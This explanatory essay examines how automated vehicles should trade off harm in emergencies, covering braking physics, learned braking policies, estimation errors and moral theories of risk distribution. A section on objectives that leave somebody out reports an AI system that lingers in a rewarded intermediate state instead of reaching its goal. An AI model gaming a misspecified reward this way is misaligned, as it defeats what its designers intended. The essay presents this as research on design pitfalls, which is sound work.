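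Maximising the chance of avoiding any crash usually goes together with minimising expected harm, but in another example the first aim requires full braking and the second requires following the agreed plan. The cars start so close together that the plan makes a crash certain, while full braking leaves a 1.8% chance of avoiding one. But the plan raises the chance of keeping total harm to 2 or less from 1.8% to 88.7%.

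The timing of the warning can matter as much as the braking rate. *LAST-V2X* (2026) describes a simulation in which the lead vehicle in a chain brakes hard, out of sight and radio range of the third. When the second vehicle relayed the warning, the third braked 1.49 seconds after the lead, and none of 10 runs ended in a collision. Without the relay, the third vehicle braked only once it could see the danger, 3.52 seconds after the lead, and 7 of 10 runs ended in a rear-end collision.

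### Letting the middle car vary its braking

In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) let the middle car change its braking from moment to moment and also accelerate. The lead and rear cars still brake as hard as they can.

When cars i and j collide, the harm to car i is

mⱼ/(mᵢ + mⱼ) × Δv²

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the masses of the two cars and Δv is the difference in their speeds just before impact. The lighter car suffers more. Adding the harms to both cars gives Δv², so the masses determine how the two share the harm of a collision but not its total.

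The 2023 analysis used Δv without the square, which can change which outcome is best. Without the square, two collisions at 3 m/s total 6, the same as one collision at 6 m/s. With the square, the two mild collisions total 18 and the severe one totals 36, so the squared formula, which is convex, favours the two mild collisions.

A collision changes the cars' speeds instantly, which makes the best sequence of actions hard to find with standard optimisation methods. Wang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions in simulation and learns to repeat those that score well. The score penalised collisions, near-collisions and abrupt changes in braking, and rewarded stopping without a crash. They trained policies (rules that map each situation to an action) with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC.

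They compared four strategies for the middle car: full braking (which they call "non-ethical"), the best constant rate from the earlier analysis, the PPO policy, and the SAC policy. The starting speeds, delays and braking limits were the same as in the 2023 example, and the vehicles weighed between 4.5 and 5.9 tonnes. Full braking caused the most harm on average at every total gap they tried, and the two learned policies caused less than the best constant rate. Longer gaps made full braking more harmful on average because the middle car braked earlier and harder than the rear car, so their speeds had more time to diverge before they collided.

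Learned policies can fail unpredictably, so Wang and colleagues also built a hybrid. Before acting, it predicts the harm from the learned policy and from the best constant rate, then uses the option with less predicted harm. To test this safeguard, they paired it with a PPO policy whose training they had stopped early. A second, larger test used hybrids based on both PPO and SAC. Each gap was between 5 and 10 metres in both tests, and the starting speeds in the larger test also varied from 18 to 22 m/s.

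| Test | Middle car's strategy | Runs with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 runs | Best constant rate | 85.3% | 9.85 |
| 5,000 runs | Partly trained PPO alone | 74.7% | 12.23 |
| 5,000 runs | Hybrid with partly trained PPO | 59.9% | 7.36 |
| 10,000 runs | Full braking | 93.9% | 33.59 |
| 10,000 runs | Best constant rate | 85.2% | 9.88 |
| 10,000 runs | Hybrid with SAC | 59.0% | 5.70 |
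| 10,000 runs | Hybrid with PPO | 59.7% | 5.62 |

In the larger test, both hybrids cut average harm by about 83% compared with full braking. Braking at the best constant rate cut it by 71%, so most of the improvement came from braking less hard.

The partly trained policy crashed less often than the best constant rate but did more harm on average, because its crashes were more violent. Comparing the two by number of collisions would therefore favour the one that is worse under the total-harm objective.

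The collision rates are high partly because the gaps were short. If the lead and rear cars both start at 20 m/s, the rear car needs 16 metres more to stop than the lead car, while the two gaps together totalled 10 to 20 metres. In many runs, the middle car could not have prevented a crash. The simulation also kept all three vehicles in a straight line and gave the middle one accurate information about the other two. The harm figures are based on squared impact speeds, so they do not translate directly into injuries.

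In one scenario, the PPO policy accelerated before braking fully. The lead car was travelling at 22 m/s, the middle car at 18 and the rear car at 20, with gaps of 5 metres in front of the middle car and 9 behind. At first the lead car was pulling away and the rear car was closing in, so there was reason to accelerate. In the same scenario, the SAC policy slowed down most of the way. It kept more distance from the car in front than the PPO policy did, but less from the car behind.

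The acceleration may not have been necessary. If the delays and braking limits were the same as in the main comparison, the stopping distances suggest that braking steadily at 5 m/s² would have kept all three cars apart. When several control sequences cause no harm, a learned policy's choice among them depends on the other terms in its score and on chance differences in training. An extreme control from a learned policy is therefore weak evidence that minimising harm required it.

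### Learned policies that use only the extremes

Researchers had noticed for some years that policies trained by reinforcement learning often push their controls to the limits, even when they could choose values in between. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) tested how much those values matter. A standard policy for continuous control draws each action from a bell curve over the whole range. They replaced the bell curve with a choice between the lowest and highest value of each control.

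They trained both kinds of policy with four algorithms on eight simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of tests. The tasks included swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a robotic finger, and making a dog, a humanoid and a four-legged robot walk or run. In the training curves they reported, the policies limited to the two extremes did about as well as the ordinary ones on most tasks.

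One exception is a version of the pole task that penalises effort. The two-value policy could swing the pole up and keep it balanced, but it kept incurring the penalty because it could not make small corrections. An ordinary policy used extreme pushes to swing the pole up and then almost none to hold it there. This resembles the car that steers hard to reach 0.58 and then goes straight.

The two-value policies might also have done well because they explored more during training, since extreme actions take a simulated robot into a wider range of situations. To check this, Seyde and colleagues trained two-value policies to imitate ordinary policies that were already trained. The imitators did well on every task except the humanoid's, which suggests that the ordinary policies were already using mostly extreme actions.

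They explain this using the maximum principle. If the reward depends only on the robot's state, the best control is generally bang-bang, meaning that each control is always at its minimum or maximum. A penalty proportional to the size of the action adds zero as a third option, while a penalty on its square generally leads to intermediate values. The total-harm objective doesn't penalise the control itself, so it falls under the first case.

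The two-value policies also performed about as well as the ordinary ones when sensors were noisy or delayed. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the robots' dynamics smoothed out the jumps in control. But they did not test road vehicles, and they warn that bang-bang control can damage real machines.

Samak and Kandhasamy (2020), in *Control Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried a bang-bang steering controller on a simulated car. It steered to one limit when the car was on one side of its intended path and to the other limit when the car was on the other side. They restricted the steering to 7 degrees each way to soften the effect. They also programmed the controller to steer straight ahead whenever the error was negligible, but it never did so during the run. The car followed the path for a while, then went out of control and crashed. They think the same kind of control might be safe for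 the accelerator and brakes, though uncomfortable.

This controller was much cruder than the sequences that the maximum principle produces, because it switched only when the car crossed the path and did not account for the car's sideways speed. In the lane example, a car that steered fully towards A until it reached the edge would arrive there moving sideways at 2 m/s. The best sequence avoids this by starting to steer back halfway. But it depends on precise timing, and real steering cannot jump instantly from one limit to the other. If the car switched 0.05 seconds late, it would go 15 centimetres past the edge.

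## What if the harm estimates are wrong or incomplete?

A vehicle can only minimise the harm it estimates, and the estimates may be wrong. In the two-person lane example, A's expected harm is 0.02x, so the vehicle should move to x = 1, where the total is 0.02. Suppose its software estimates A's harm as 0.031x instead. The estimated total is then

0.031x + 0.03(1 − x) = 0.03 + 0.001x

This rises with x, so the vehicle moves to x = 0. The true total there is 0.03, 50% higher than at x = 1, and B bears all of it.

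### Why errors can move the vehicle across the lane

When total harm is lowest at an edge of the lane, the choice depends only on which of the two coefficients is larger. An error in the estimates changes the choice only if it reverses their order, in which case the vehicle moves to the opposite edge. For example, estimating A's coefficient as 0.029 (45% too high) would leave the vehicle at x = 1, but estimating it as 0.031 (55% too high) would move it to the other edge.

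An intermediate minimum is much less sensitive to such errors. In the convex version of the lane, with k = 10, one person on A's side and five on B's, the best position is 0.58. If the software overestimates the harm to the person on A's side by the same 55%, the vehicle moves to 0.56 and the true total harm rises by only 2.4%. The increase is small because the curve of total harm is almost flat around an intermediate minimum.

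In the earlier case where A's harm is 0.0299x, almost as steep as B's, overestimating A's harm by 0.5% would be enough to send the vehicle to the wrong side. This mistake is trivial by the total-harm objective, because the total would rise by only 0.0001, but B would go from no risk to the greatest risk the vehicle could impose.

Errors also make the chosen option look safer than it is. Suppose both edges have a true total of 0.025, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.005 too high or 0.005 too low. Three times in four, at least one estimate is too low, and the vehicle picks an edge with a low estimate. The estimated total for the chosen edge therefore averages 0.0225. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. It gets worse as the number of options grows, because at least one large underestimate becomes more likely.

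A vehicle also makes its choice repeatedly. Roff (2018) points out in *The folly of trolleys* that it has incomplete information each time, because its sensors have limited range, objects block their view, and the scene changes while the software processes the readings. Suppose A's true coefficient is 0.029 and each new estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.002. About 31% of the estimates will then be above 0.03, which would make the vehicle choose the wrong side. If the errors are independent and the software makes a new plan ten times a second, the plan will reverse about four times a second. The passengers would feel the vehicle jerk from side to side well before it reached either edge. Real errors tend to persist from one moment to the next, so a real plan would reverse less often, and a penalty on changing the plan would reduce reversals further.

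### How software estimates collision risk

The vehicle in the lane example would go wrong only if its estimates were far off, so their accuracy matters. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) developed a method for calculating the expected severity of a collision between an automated vehicle and another road user at a given moment. The method covers the vehicle and the road user with overlapping circles, because a computer can quickly check whether circles touch. It uses bell curves to describe the uncertainty about the other road user's position, heading and speed. It then calculates the probability of each kind of contact and multiplies it by the severity of that contact.

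Severity depends on the masses and speeds of the two vehicles and on which parts of them meet. For the tests, Tolksdorf and colleagues set the severity weights by hand at 20 where the front of one vehicle met the middle of the other, 5 where two fronts met, and 1 everywhere else. In simulated side collisions at 50 km/h, the risk peaked at 121,000 when the other car hit the middle of the vehicle, 107,000 near the front, and 69,000 near the rear. (The paper gives the drop from front to rear as 64%, but these figures make it 36%.) This order reflects the chosen weights, so it is not independent evidence about which crashes are worse.

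The method is fast, taking 0.26 milliseconds per estimate on a laptop with two circles per vehicle and 0.43 milliseconds with three. For example, checking a path at 30 moments against two other road users would take 60 estimates, or about 26 milliseconds with three circles. A planner that replanned from scratch ten times a second could compare three such paths each time.

The choice of severity formula could still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s can hit either an oncoming car or the back of a car ahead, both travelling at 5 m/s. The formula adds the squares of the speeds for a head-on crash and subtracts them for a rear-end crash, so before weighting it makes the head-on crash 1.25 times as severe (250 against 200). Wang and colleagues used the square of the relative speed, which would make the head-on crash four times as severe (400 against 100). If the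 head-on crash endangered one person and the rear-end crash two, a planner would choose the head-on crash with the first formula and the rear-end crash with the second.

The circles stick out slightly beyond the vehicles, so the method overestimates the probability of a collision and, if the bell curves are right, never underestimates it. This is a sensible precaution with a single obstacle, but in the lane, overestimating the harm to A moves the vehicle towards B. Overestimating is therefore not a safe error when reducing one person's risk raises another's. Overestimating both harms by the same proportion would not change the choice, but the proportions may differ. For example, three circles covering a car 5 metres long and 2.2 metres wide stick out about 28 centimetres on each side, whereas one circle can fit a pedestrian closely.

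### The argument for always braking in a straight line

Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that a car should not try to compare victims in an emergency, because braking hard in a straight line is always the least risky response. The argument concerns a single, well-maintained car that will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves, but will not hit another vehicle on the road.

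A car brakes and turns using the grip of its tyres, which is limited. Turning leaves less grip for braking, so any collision happens at a higher speed. If braking and turning together need more grip than the tyres have, the tyres start to slide, and sliding tyres grip less than rolling ones. The swerve also has to be sharp, because the obstacle is already too close for the car to stop.

A sliding car may spin and hit something side-on, which is much more dangerous for the people inside than a frontal impact. Davnall cites estimates by D. C. Richards that a driver's risk of death at 30 mph is 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in a side impact. At 40 mph, the figures are 17% and 85%. A spinning car is also harder for other people to avoid.

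Swerving could therefore be right only if the car had good evidence that it would lead to a much less harmful collision. Davnall doubts that a car could have such evidence. Its sensors detect people from the side, so it might count two people on the pavement and miss two more standing behind them. It cannot easily detect who is frail. Children who have run into the road may jump back onto the pavement just as the car swerves towards it. The car would also need data on the road's grip, the height of the kerb, and whether the verge hides a ditch. Some of this information could come from databases or street cameras, but collecting it on everybody would be a serious breach of privacy.

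The point about grip is weaker than the point about information, which is the strongest part of the argument because it applies even to a car with perfect control of its steering.

### How much braking does steering cost?

Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so the feasible set is roughly a disc, as described earlier. *Parsimonious disturbance-aware minimum-time planning with parametric uncertainty* (2026) applies a limit of this kind to each axle. Under such a limit, using 28% of the grip to steer leaves 96% for braking. Davnall instead describes the two forces as "added together", which would leave only 72%.

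The car from the previous section shows how much this matters. It is travelling at 15 m/s with an obstacle 12 metres ahead, and its tyres can provide 8 m/s² in any direction. If it brakes in a straight line, it reaches the obstacle at 5.7 m/s. If it uses 28% of its grip to steer, it gets there with a forward speed of 6.4 m/s but has moved 1.4 metres sideways, which may be enough to miss a pedestrian. This illustrative calculation assumes the car is a point that can steer instantly, so a real car would move less far sideways.

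Steering also gains an advantage over braking as speed rises. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, but a car with these tyres needs about 0.7 seconds to move 2 metres sideways at any speed. Above about 41 km/h, the car travels a shorter distance in that time than it would need to stop.

*Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) includes a simulation in which a car is travelling at 22.2 m/s (80 km/h) when a pedestrian comes out from beside a house 29.7 metres ahead. The car needs 40.8 metres to brake safely, so it steers round the pedestrian and continues. If the whole 40.8 metres is braking at a constant rate, the car would have reached the pedestrian at about 42 km/h had it braked in a straight line.

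The simulation is a counterexample to Davnall's broader claim that a self-driving car never has good reason to swerve when its own motion is the main source of danger. It is not quite Davnall's dilemma, because swerving would take the car into empty space.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) compares the two responses more systematically. It simulates a truck blocking the road at a T-junction, using 1,165 combinations of the car's speed and the time left before impact. On a dry road, braking alone avoided a collision in 45% of cases, while steering strategies avoided one in 81%. Steering also reduced the average impact speed from 18.9 km/h to about 9 km/h. Braking alone never prevented the crash above about 56 km/h, while steering still prevented about 35% of crashes at 72 km/h.

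Steering had limits too. With 0.7 seconds or less to go, no strategy avoided more than 27% of collisions. With one second to go on a very slippery road, the car could not avoid a collision at any speed tested. In eight runs that varied the width of the gap beside the truck, steering round it always failed when the gap was narrow, while braking succeeded half the time. Arab and colleagues also assumed that the car correctly detected the truck, the road and everything else. Their results therefore show what a car could gain by steering if it knew where the free space was, and Davnall doubts it would know this.

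Tests of real vehicles give some support for steering to avoid collisions. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) reports 44 tests of prototypes designed to protect cyclists and pedestrians. The cars avoided a collision in every test, including eight at 30 to 60 km/h that involved steering. But these were planned scenarios, and a car can still lose control if its software models the car incorrectly. In *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026), an ordinary controller only just kept the rear tyres within their limit when the sedan it was designed for braked in a turn. With a sports car, the same controller exceeded the limit. A version that allowed for uncertainty kept a margin and stayed within the limit.

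Straight-line braking also relies on estimates, and a car that overestimates its grip will start braking too late. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) simulated automatic braking in 925 crash cases. The system avoided 36.4% of the crashes without data on how slippery the road was, and 62.3% with it. The version with this data also dropped one of the conditions for triggering the brakes, so the data explains only part of the improvement.

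### Other vehicles and ordinary driving

Davnall limits the firm conclusion to single vehicles because a car behind changes the problem. In one example, a tarpaulin blows into the road while a large truck is following too closely. Braking so hard that the truck hits the car would be a mistake, judged by its outcome. Davnall still thinks a general policy of emergency stops is worth considering. Rear-end impacts usually happen at low relative speeds, the follower is normally at fault, and a car allowed to decide which obstacles are worth hitting could make worse mistakes.

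Such a policy can increase harm, though. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, full braking caused more than three times as much average harm as the best constant braking rate, although the short gaps they simulated may exaggerate the harm it would cause on real roads.

Braking can also be the wrong response to an oncoming vehicle. In *Optimal motion control for collision avoidance*, Arikere, Yang and Klomp (2019) studied a car turning left at 30 km/h across the path of a vehicle approaching at 40 km/h. They assumed that the driver wanted to cross first, and used the maximum principle to find the manoeuvre that left the largest gap, which was 3.2 metres. This manoeuvre uses all of the tyres' grip to steer and accelerate. Braking too little or at the wrong moment could leave the car in the other vehicle's path. But accelerating could do the same if the oncoming vehicle would otherwise have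 passed first, so this manoeuvre also depends on a good estimate.

Davnall's argument does not settle how a car should position itself before an emergency. Even if the car always brakes in a straight line, its position in the lane affects what is in its path. Moving 20 centimetres away from a cyclist uses almost no grip and is unlikely to startle anybody, but it may bring the car closer to someone else. Goodall's point about software repeating small imbalances of risk therefore still applies, as do the surveys on where in the lane people want the car to drive. As a precaution, Davnall recommends driving more slowly where lanes are narrow or corners are sharp, so that an emergency stop will not carry the car out of its lane.

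### When the objective leaves somebody out

Even with perfect estimates, a vehicle can make a bad choice if its objective leaves somebody out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed this problem for AI systems in general. In their model, a person values several things, each with a lowest possible level, and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one thing can increase only if another decreases. A robot maximises an objective that counts only some of these things.

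They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, everything its objective ignores will be at the lowest possible level. If one of those things were still above that level, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something its objective counts, and get a higher score. It would not yet have reached its best state.

In the earlier braking example, the best choice was to brake at 83% of the maximum, which gives the driver behind an expected harm of 0.014. If the objective leaves out that driver, it includes only the harm to the person ahead, 0.1(1 − b)² at a fraction b of full braking, so the vehicle brakes fully. The expected harm to the driver behind then rises to 0.020, the highest it can be. The omission turns an intermediate choice into an extreme one, even though both harm curves are convex. A policy of always making an emergency stop has the same effect.

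Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving an ignored quantity to its minimum is not necessarily bad overall. In a second theorem, they give conditions under which the person's well-being falls below any given level. Roughly, every sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one ignored quantity must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for instance, when each quantity contributes separately to well-being and to resource use, each always uses some minimum amount of resources, and its value relative to the resources it uses shrinks towards zero as the quantity grows.

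Harm to people on the road has an upper limit, so the unlimited loss in the theorem cannot occur here, but the loss can still be large. If the vehicle behind were a crowded minibus with an expected harm of 0.2b², the best choice would be to brake at a third of the maximum, for a total expected harm of 0.067. Ignoring the minibus would lead to full braking and a total of 0.2, three times as much.

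A sensor that misses somebody has the same effect as a designer who leaves them out. In the convex lane with k = 10, if the vehicle detected the five people on B's side but not the one person on A's, it would move all the way to A's side, and total expected harm would be 1.00 instead of 0.030.

Leaving someone's interests out of the objective does no damage if they coincide with interests that it counts. When a car brakes for a pedestrian with nobody behind, the impact is also milder for the car's occupants, so an objective that ignored the occupants would still protect them. It would not protect them if the car could avoid the pedestrian by hitting a wall, because their safety would then conflict with the pedestrian's.

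An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something that is useful only as a means. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an AI system can pass through an intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Reaching the goal earns 100 points but sends the system back to the start for about 1,000 steps, so repeatedly pursuing the goal earns an average of about 0.1 points per step. If the designer mistakenly gives 5 points for each step in the intermediate state, the system earns more by staying there and never reaching the goal. Similarly, a learned driving policy that earned a small bonus for every second at a safe distance from other cars might wait at a junction indefinitely.

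Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing anything its objective leaves out. In the braking example, the vehicle could brake only as hard as it can without making the driver behind worse off. But the software must be able to identify what to leave unchanged, so this remedy cannot protect a person whom the designers did not anticipate and the sensors did not detect. The other remedy is for people to keep updating the objective as the robot's effects become clear, which works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Nobody can do this during an emergency that lasts a second or two, but designers can update the objective between software versions, using what they learn from crashes and near misses.

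## Is it right to lower total harm by putting most of the risk on one person?

Moving from the middle of the lane to x = 1 lowers the total expected harm but doubles A's. Whether a vehicle may do this depends on who bears the risk, which is easy to confuse with how hard the vehicle brakes or steers.

A vehicle can use extreme controls without moving risk from one person to another. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian stepping out in front of an automated car on a two-lane road. If braking in its lane would not prevent a collision and the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross the centre line to avoid the pedestrian. If another vehicle is coming, the automated car should stay in its lane and brake and steer as hard as it can to soften the impact. In both cases the car may reach the limit of its tyres, but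 it puts nobody else in danger.

A vehicle can also put all the risk on one person while steering very gently. In the metre-wide version of the lane, a car with ten seconds to move from the middle to the edge needs a sideways acceleration of only 0.02 m/s², about 1/200 of what its steering can provide. The passengers would hardly notice, but A would bear all the expected harm. The moral objections to the total-harm objective are mostly about this kind of distribution, and they apply however smoothly the car drives.

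### The case for minimising the total

The simplest argument in favour is that an injury to A matters as much as the same injury to B, so the vehicle should choose the position where fewer people are hurt. If a harm of 1 means one serious injury, a thousand passes through the lane would injure 20 people on average at x = 1 and 25 in the middle. Anyone who prefers the middle has to explain why reducing A's risk justifies five more injuries. The argument assumes that harms to different people can be added together, which its critics dispute.

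*Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) sets out, and then criticises, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller's version of another argument, which starts from self-interest. If owners could choose how their cars behave in a crash, each would be safer in a car that put its occupants first, whatever others chose. But if everyone chose such a car, everyone would be in more danger than if all cars minimised total harm. Even selfish people therefore have a reason to want one compulsory rule.

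To choose between rules, Gogoll and Müller point out that nobody knows which position they will occupy in a future accident, and conclude that a rational person should treat every position as equally likely. In the lane example, someone with an equal chance of being A or B has an expected harm of 0.010 at x = 1, 0.0125 in the middle and 0.015 at x = 0. This expected harm is always half the total, so it is lowest where the total is lowest.

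The economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning in 1953 about how a society should distribute goods. If a person has a 1/N chance of being in each of N positions, their expected utility is Σᵢ(1/N)Uᵢ. This is also the group's average utility, so a person who maximises their own expected utility maximises the group's average.

The assumption of equal chances is open to doubt. Gogoll and Müller take it as a fact that people do not know whether they will be inside the car or outside it, but somebody who cycles everywhere knows that they will seldom be inside. Harsanyi avoids this problem by treating ignorance as a requirement of fairness. But then the argument no longer rests on self-interest alone, and a critic can ask why fairness should require people to ignore everything except their chance of being hurt.

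Hübner and White's main objection is that the same reasoning would justify the "survival lottery", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris. Whenever two or more patients need organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person and transplant the organs. Fewer people die, and the lottery is more likely to save any given person than to kill them. Self-interested people who did not know their own position should therefore vote for it, yet most people find it unacceptable.

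A defender of the total-harm objective can reply that the lottery kills somebody who was safe, whereas A and B are both already in danger. The vehicle has to pass between them somewhere, and every position puts at least one of them at some risk. This is a good reply for the lane example, but not for a case where the vehicle could save several people by driving at someone on the pavement who was otherwise safe.

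### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one person. It makes sense for someone to accept a painful treatment now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gets the benefit. When the vehicle moves from the middle of the lane to x = 1, A's expected harm rises by 0.010 and B's falls by 0.015, so the total falls by 0.005, but no individual receives that net saving. Rawls concluded that a better total does not by itself justify the loss to the person who bears it.

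But B can make the same complaint if the vehicle stays in the middle, because B then bears an expected harm of 0.015 that the vehicle could remove. B loses more from staying than A loses from moving. The separateness of persons therefore weakens one justification for x = 1, but it does not show that x = 1 is wrong or that any other position is right.

Rawls and Harsanyi both asked what principles people would agree to if they did not know who they would be. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic terms of their society would protect the worst position rather than gamble on averages. In 2017, the philosopher Derek Leben turned Rawls's idea into a rule for vehicles. The vehicle estimates each person's chance of survival under each option and picks the option in which the worst-off person has the best chance. If options tie, it compares the next worst-off person in each.

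If expected harm is used as a proxy for the chance of death, Leben's rule puts the vehicle at x = 0.6. A and B then each have an expected harm of 0.012, for a total of 0.024.

Leben's rule does not depend on how many people are in danger. Suppose a car can either expose one person to a 60% chance of death or expose ten others to a 59% chance each. Under the rule, the car endangers the ten because 59% is slightly better than 60%, so 5.9 people die on average instead of 0.6. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven would have a 54% chance of dying if the car endangered the ten and a 5% chance if it endangered the one, so it is hard to believe that they would choose to endanger the ten.

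### Rights and uninvolved people

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), also began from the separateness of persons but drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that people are not resources for one another's use, so their rights are side constraints. On his view, if hitting one person would violate that person's rights, the vehicle may not do it even to prevent two similar violations. Giving harm to that person more weight in the total would not guarantee this protection, because a large enough benefit to others could still outweigh it.

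Side constraints are difficult to apply to risk. Every car journey puts other people at some risk, so a constraint against imposing any risk at all would forbid driving. Nozick asked how small a probability of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates a right, but he found no clear dividing line. The lane poses another problem, because A and B have the same rights. A constraint favours one of them only if hitting that person would be a wrong, while hitting the other would be only a failure to help.

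Hübner and White distinguish people who are involved in a crash from people who are not, and offer two ways to draw the line. One comes from Philippa Foot, who compared two doctors. One doctor has a limited supply of a drug and gives it to five patients instead of a sixth who would need all of it. The other kills a patient and uses the organs to save five. In both cases one person dies and five live, but only the second doctor violates a right not to be harmed, which is stronger than a right to be helped. On this reading, uninvolved people are those who would be unhurt if the car took no action.

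The other way to define who is uninvolved comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In one of her cases, a trolley is heading for five railway workers who have been warned of the danger and are paid extra for it. A picnicker is on the side track because the mayor, who is at the switch, invited them there and promised they would be safe. Thomson thinks the picnicker has a stronger claim on the mayor than the workers do, so the mayor should not turn the trolley. On this reading, people are uninvolved if they can reasonably expect to be safe where they are and have not accepted the risks of traffic.

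The two readings often agree, but not always:

| Person | Reading based on rights | Reading based on claims |
|---|---|---|
| Customer at a pavement café, out of the car's path | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |
| Driver in the next lane, out of the car's path | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Pedestrian on the pavement, in the path of a skidding car | Involved | Uninvolved |
| Pedestrian who has run into the road in front of the car | Involved | Involved |

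Hübner and White do not choose between the readings. They conclude that, on either reading, the car should not hit an uninvolved person to save people who are involved, but should still minimise harm among the involved.

Foot's own view of the trolley problem is a difficulty for the rights-based reading. She thought the driver of a runaway trolley should steer towards the one person instead of the five, because the driver will harm somebody on either track. If an automated car is like that driver, the rights-based reading gives no extra protection to a bystander. Hübner and White reply that the programmer is more like a passer-by who finds the switch. Their reply is not very convincing, because a passer-by did nothing to set the trolley in motion, whereas a manufacturer builds the car and sends it onto the road.

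The reading based on rights also gives no clear answer in the lane, because a vehicle that is always steering has no obvious way to do nothing. But under the reading based on claims, if A and B are both road users, both are involved, so the vehicle should minimise total harm by going to x = 1. Hübner and White's view therefore protects the customer at the café, but not the safer of two road users.

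### Lawlor's argument against swerving

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a stricter rule, that a car should not swerve around somebody in its path if swerving would put anyone else at risk. Davnall gives similar advice based on the physics of tyres and the limits of sensors, but Lawlor's reasons are moral, and Lawlor thinks a car should swerve if the space beside it is empty.

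In one of Lawlor's cases, seven adults are waiting to cross a road in Britain, where cars drive on the left. The first correctly judges that she has time to cross the approaching car's lane, and runs to the empty far side of the road. Five friends follow too late and are in the car's lane when it arrives. The seventh stays on the pavement. The car can brake and hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left and hit the person on the pavement.

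Most people would reject swerving onto the pavement, even if they would turn a trolley onto a track with one person on it. Lawlor argues that this is because the pavement is a safe space, which a car may not drive into even to save more lives. More generally, people are in a safe space unless they are somewhere they should not be. The first runner therefore has this protection too, though Lawlor admits that this is more controversial. The passengers of a car that is driving legally also have it.

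Lawlor bases the rule on where people are, not on whether they are to blame for the danger. A car could not easily detect whether a pedestrian stepped into the road, was pushed, or was blown there by a strong wind. And if a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light, only the rider is at fault, but the car cannot hit one without the other.

Lawlor argues that the rule that kills the fewest people might lower the average risk while raising the risk to careful people, because a car could swerve into one cautious pedestrian to avoid five reckless ones. Lawlor is replying to the objection that people who wanted to stay alive would choose that rule. A rule that protects safe spaces also gives people more control over their own safety, and so more reason to be careful. Lawlor suggests that this could make the roads safer overall.

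The rule is hardest to defend when swerving would impose only a small risk. In another of Lawlor's cases, a truck appears in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays on course, there is a 90% chance of a collision, which would give each passenger a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, there is a 10% chance that it hits a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 10% chance of dying. Lawlor thinks the car should not swerve, even though staying on course results in 1.8 expected deaths among the passengers, compared with 0.01 for the pedestrian if it swerves.

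Lawlor argues for this by comparing the pedestrian with a healthy visitor to a hospital. Suppose a surgeon could save five people by performing a procedure on the visitor without consent, and the procedure had a 1% chance of killing the visitor. Lawlor thinks this would clearly be wrong, and leaves it to opponents to explain why the pedestrian is different. One possible explanation is that doctors can ask for consent but drivers can't, and everyone who uses the roads puts other people at small risks without asking them.

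Lawlor also accepts some risks of this kind. A car is allowed to brake hard for a motorcycle, even though this endangers the people in the car behind, because the driver behind is responsible for leaving enough space. Lawlor's argument therefore depends more on who is responsible for avoiding each danger than on a ban on imposing risk.

Lawlor, like Hübner and White, relies on intuitions about cases, which is also a weakness. In experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene, most people objected to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, but most accepted dropping him through a trapdoor for the same purpose. It is hard to see why this difference should matter morally. Thomson herself later changed her mind about whether a passer-by may turn the trolley, as Hölzer points out in *Enter Technico* (2025).

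### Duties that drivers already have

Chris Gerdes, a Stanford University engineer and one of D'Amato's co-authors, argues that society has already settled how drivers should treat one another. In an interview in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he describes traffic law and court decisions as a social contract that requires drivers to take care not to endanger other road users. An automated car owes this duty to everyone, so it may not break its duty to one person to get out of a conflict with another.

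If a cyclist suddenly enters its lane, an autonomous car should do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist except swerve into an oncoming car whose driver is obeying the law. Gerdes thinks that drivers who follow the rules are entitled to expect that it won't, and that no system could calculate the outcomes of a crash well enough to justify swerving into them.

However, the law that Gerdes relies on does involve weighing harms. D'Amato and colleagues describe the necessity defence, which excuses a driver who breaks a traffic rule to avoid an imminent danger. Florida's version requires, among other conditions, that the harm avoided outweigh the harm caused. They simplify this comparison by counting any collision as harm, regardless of severity.

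This simplification makes the rule easier to program, but it can lead to bad decisions. If a car could avoid killing a child by scraping the side of an oncoming van, D'Amato and colleagues' principles would forbid it, because the car would cause one collision to avoid another. Many people would think the car should scrape the van to save the child.

The step from law to ethics is also open to question. D'Amato and colleagues appeal to a version of social contract theory in which ethics requires only that we follow our legal duties. But laws can be mistaken, and legislators wrote these laws for people who have a fraction of a second to react, not for companies that have years to prepare. Lawlor also appeals to legal responsibilities, but only on the grounds that these particular laws are good.

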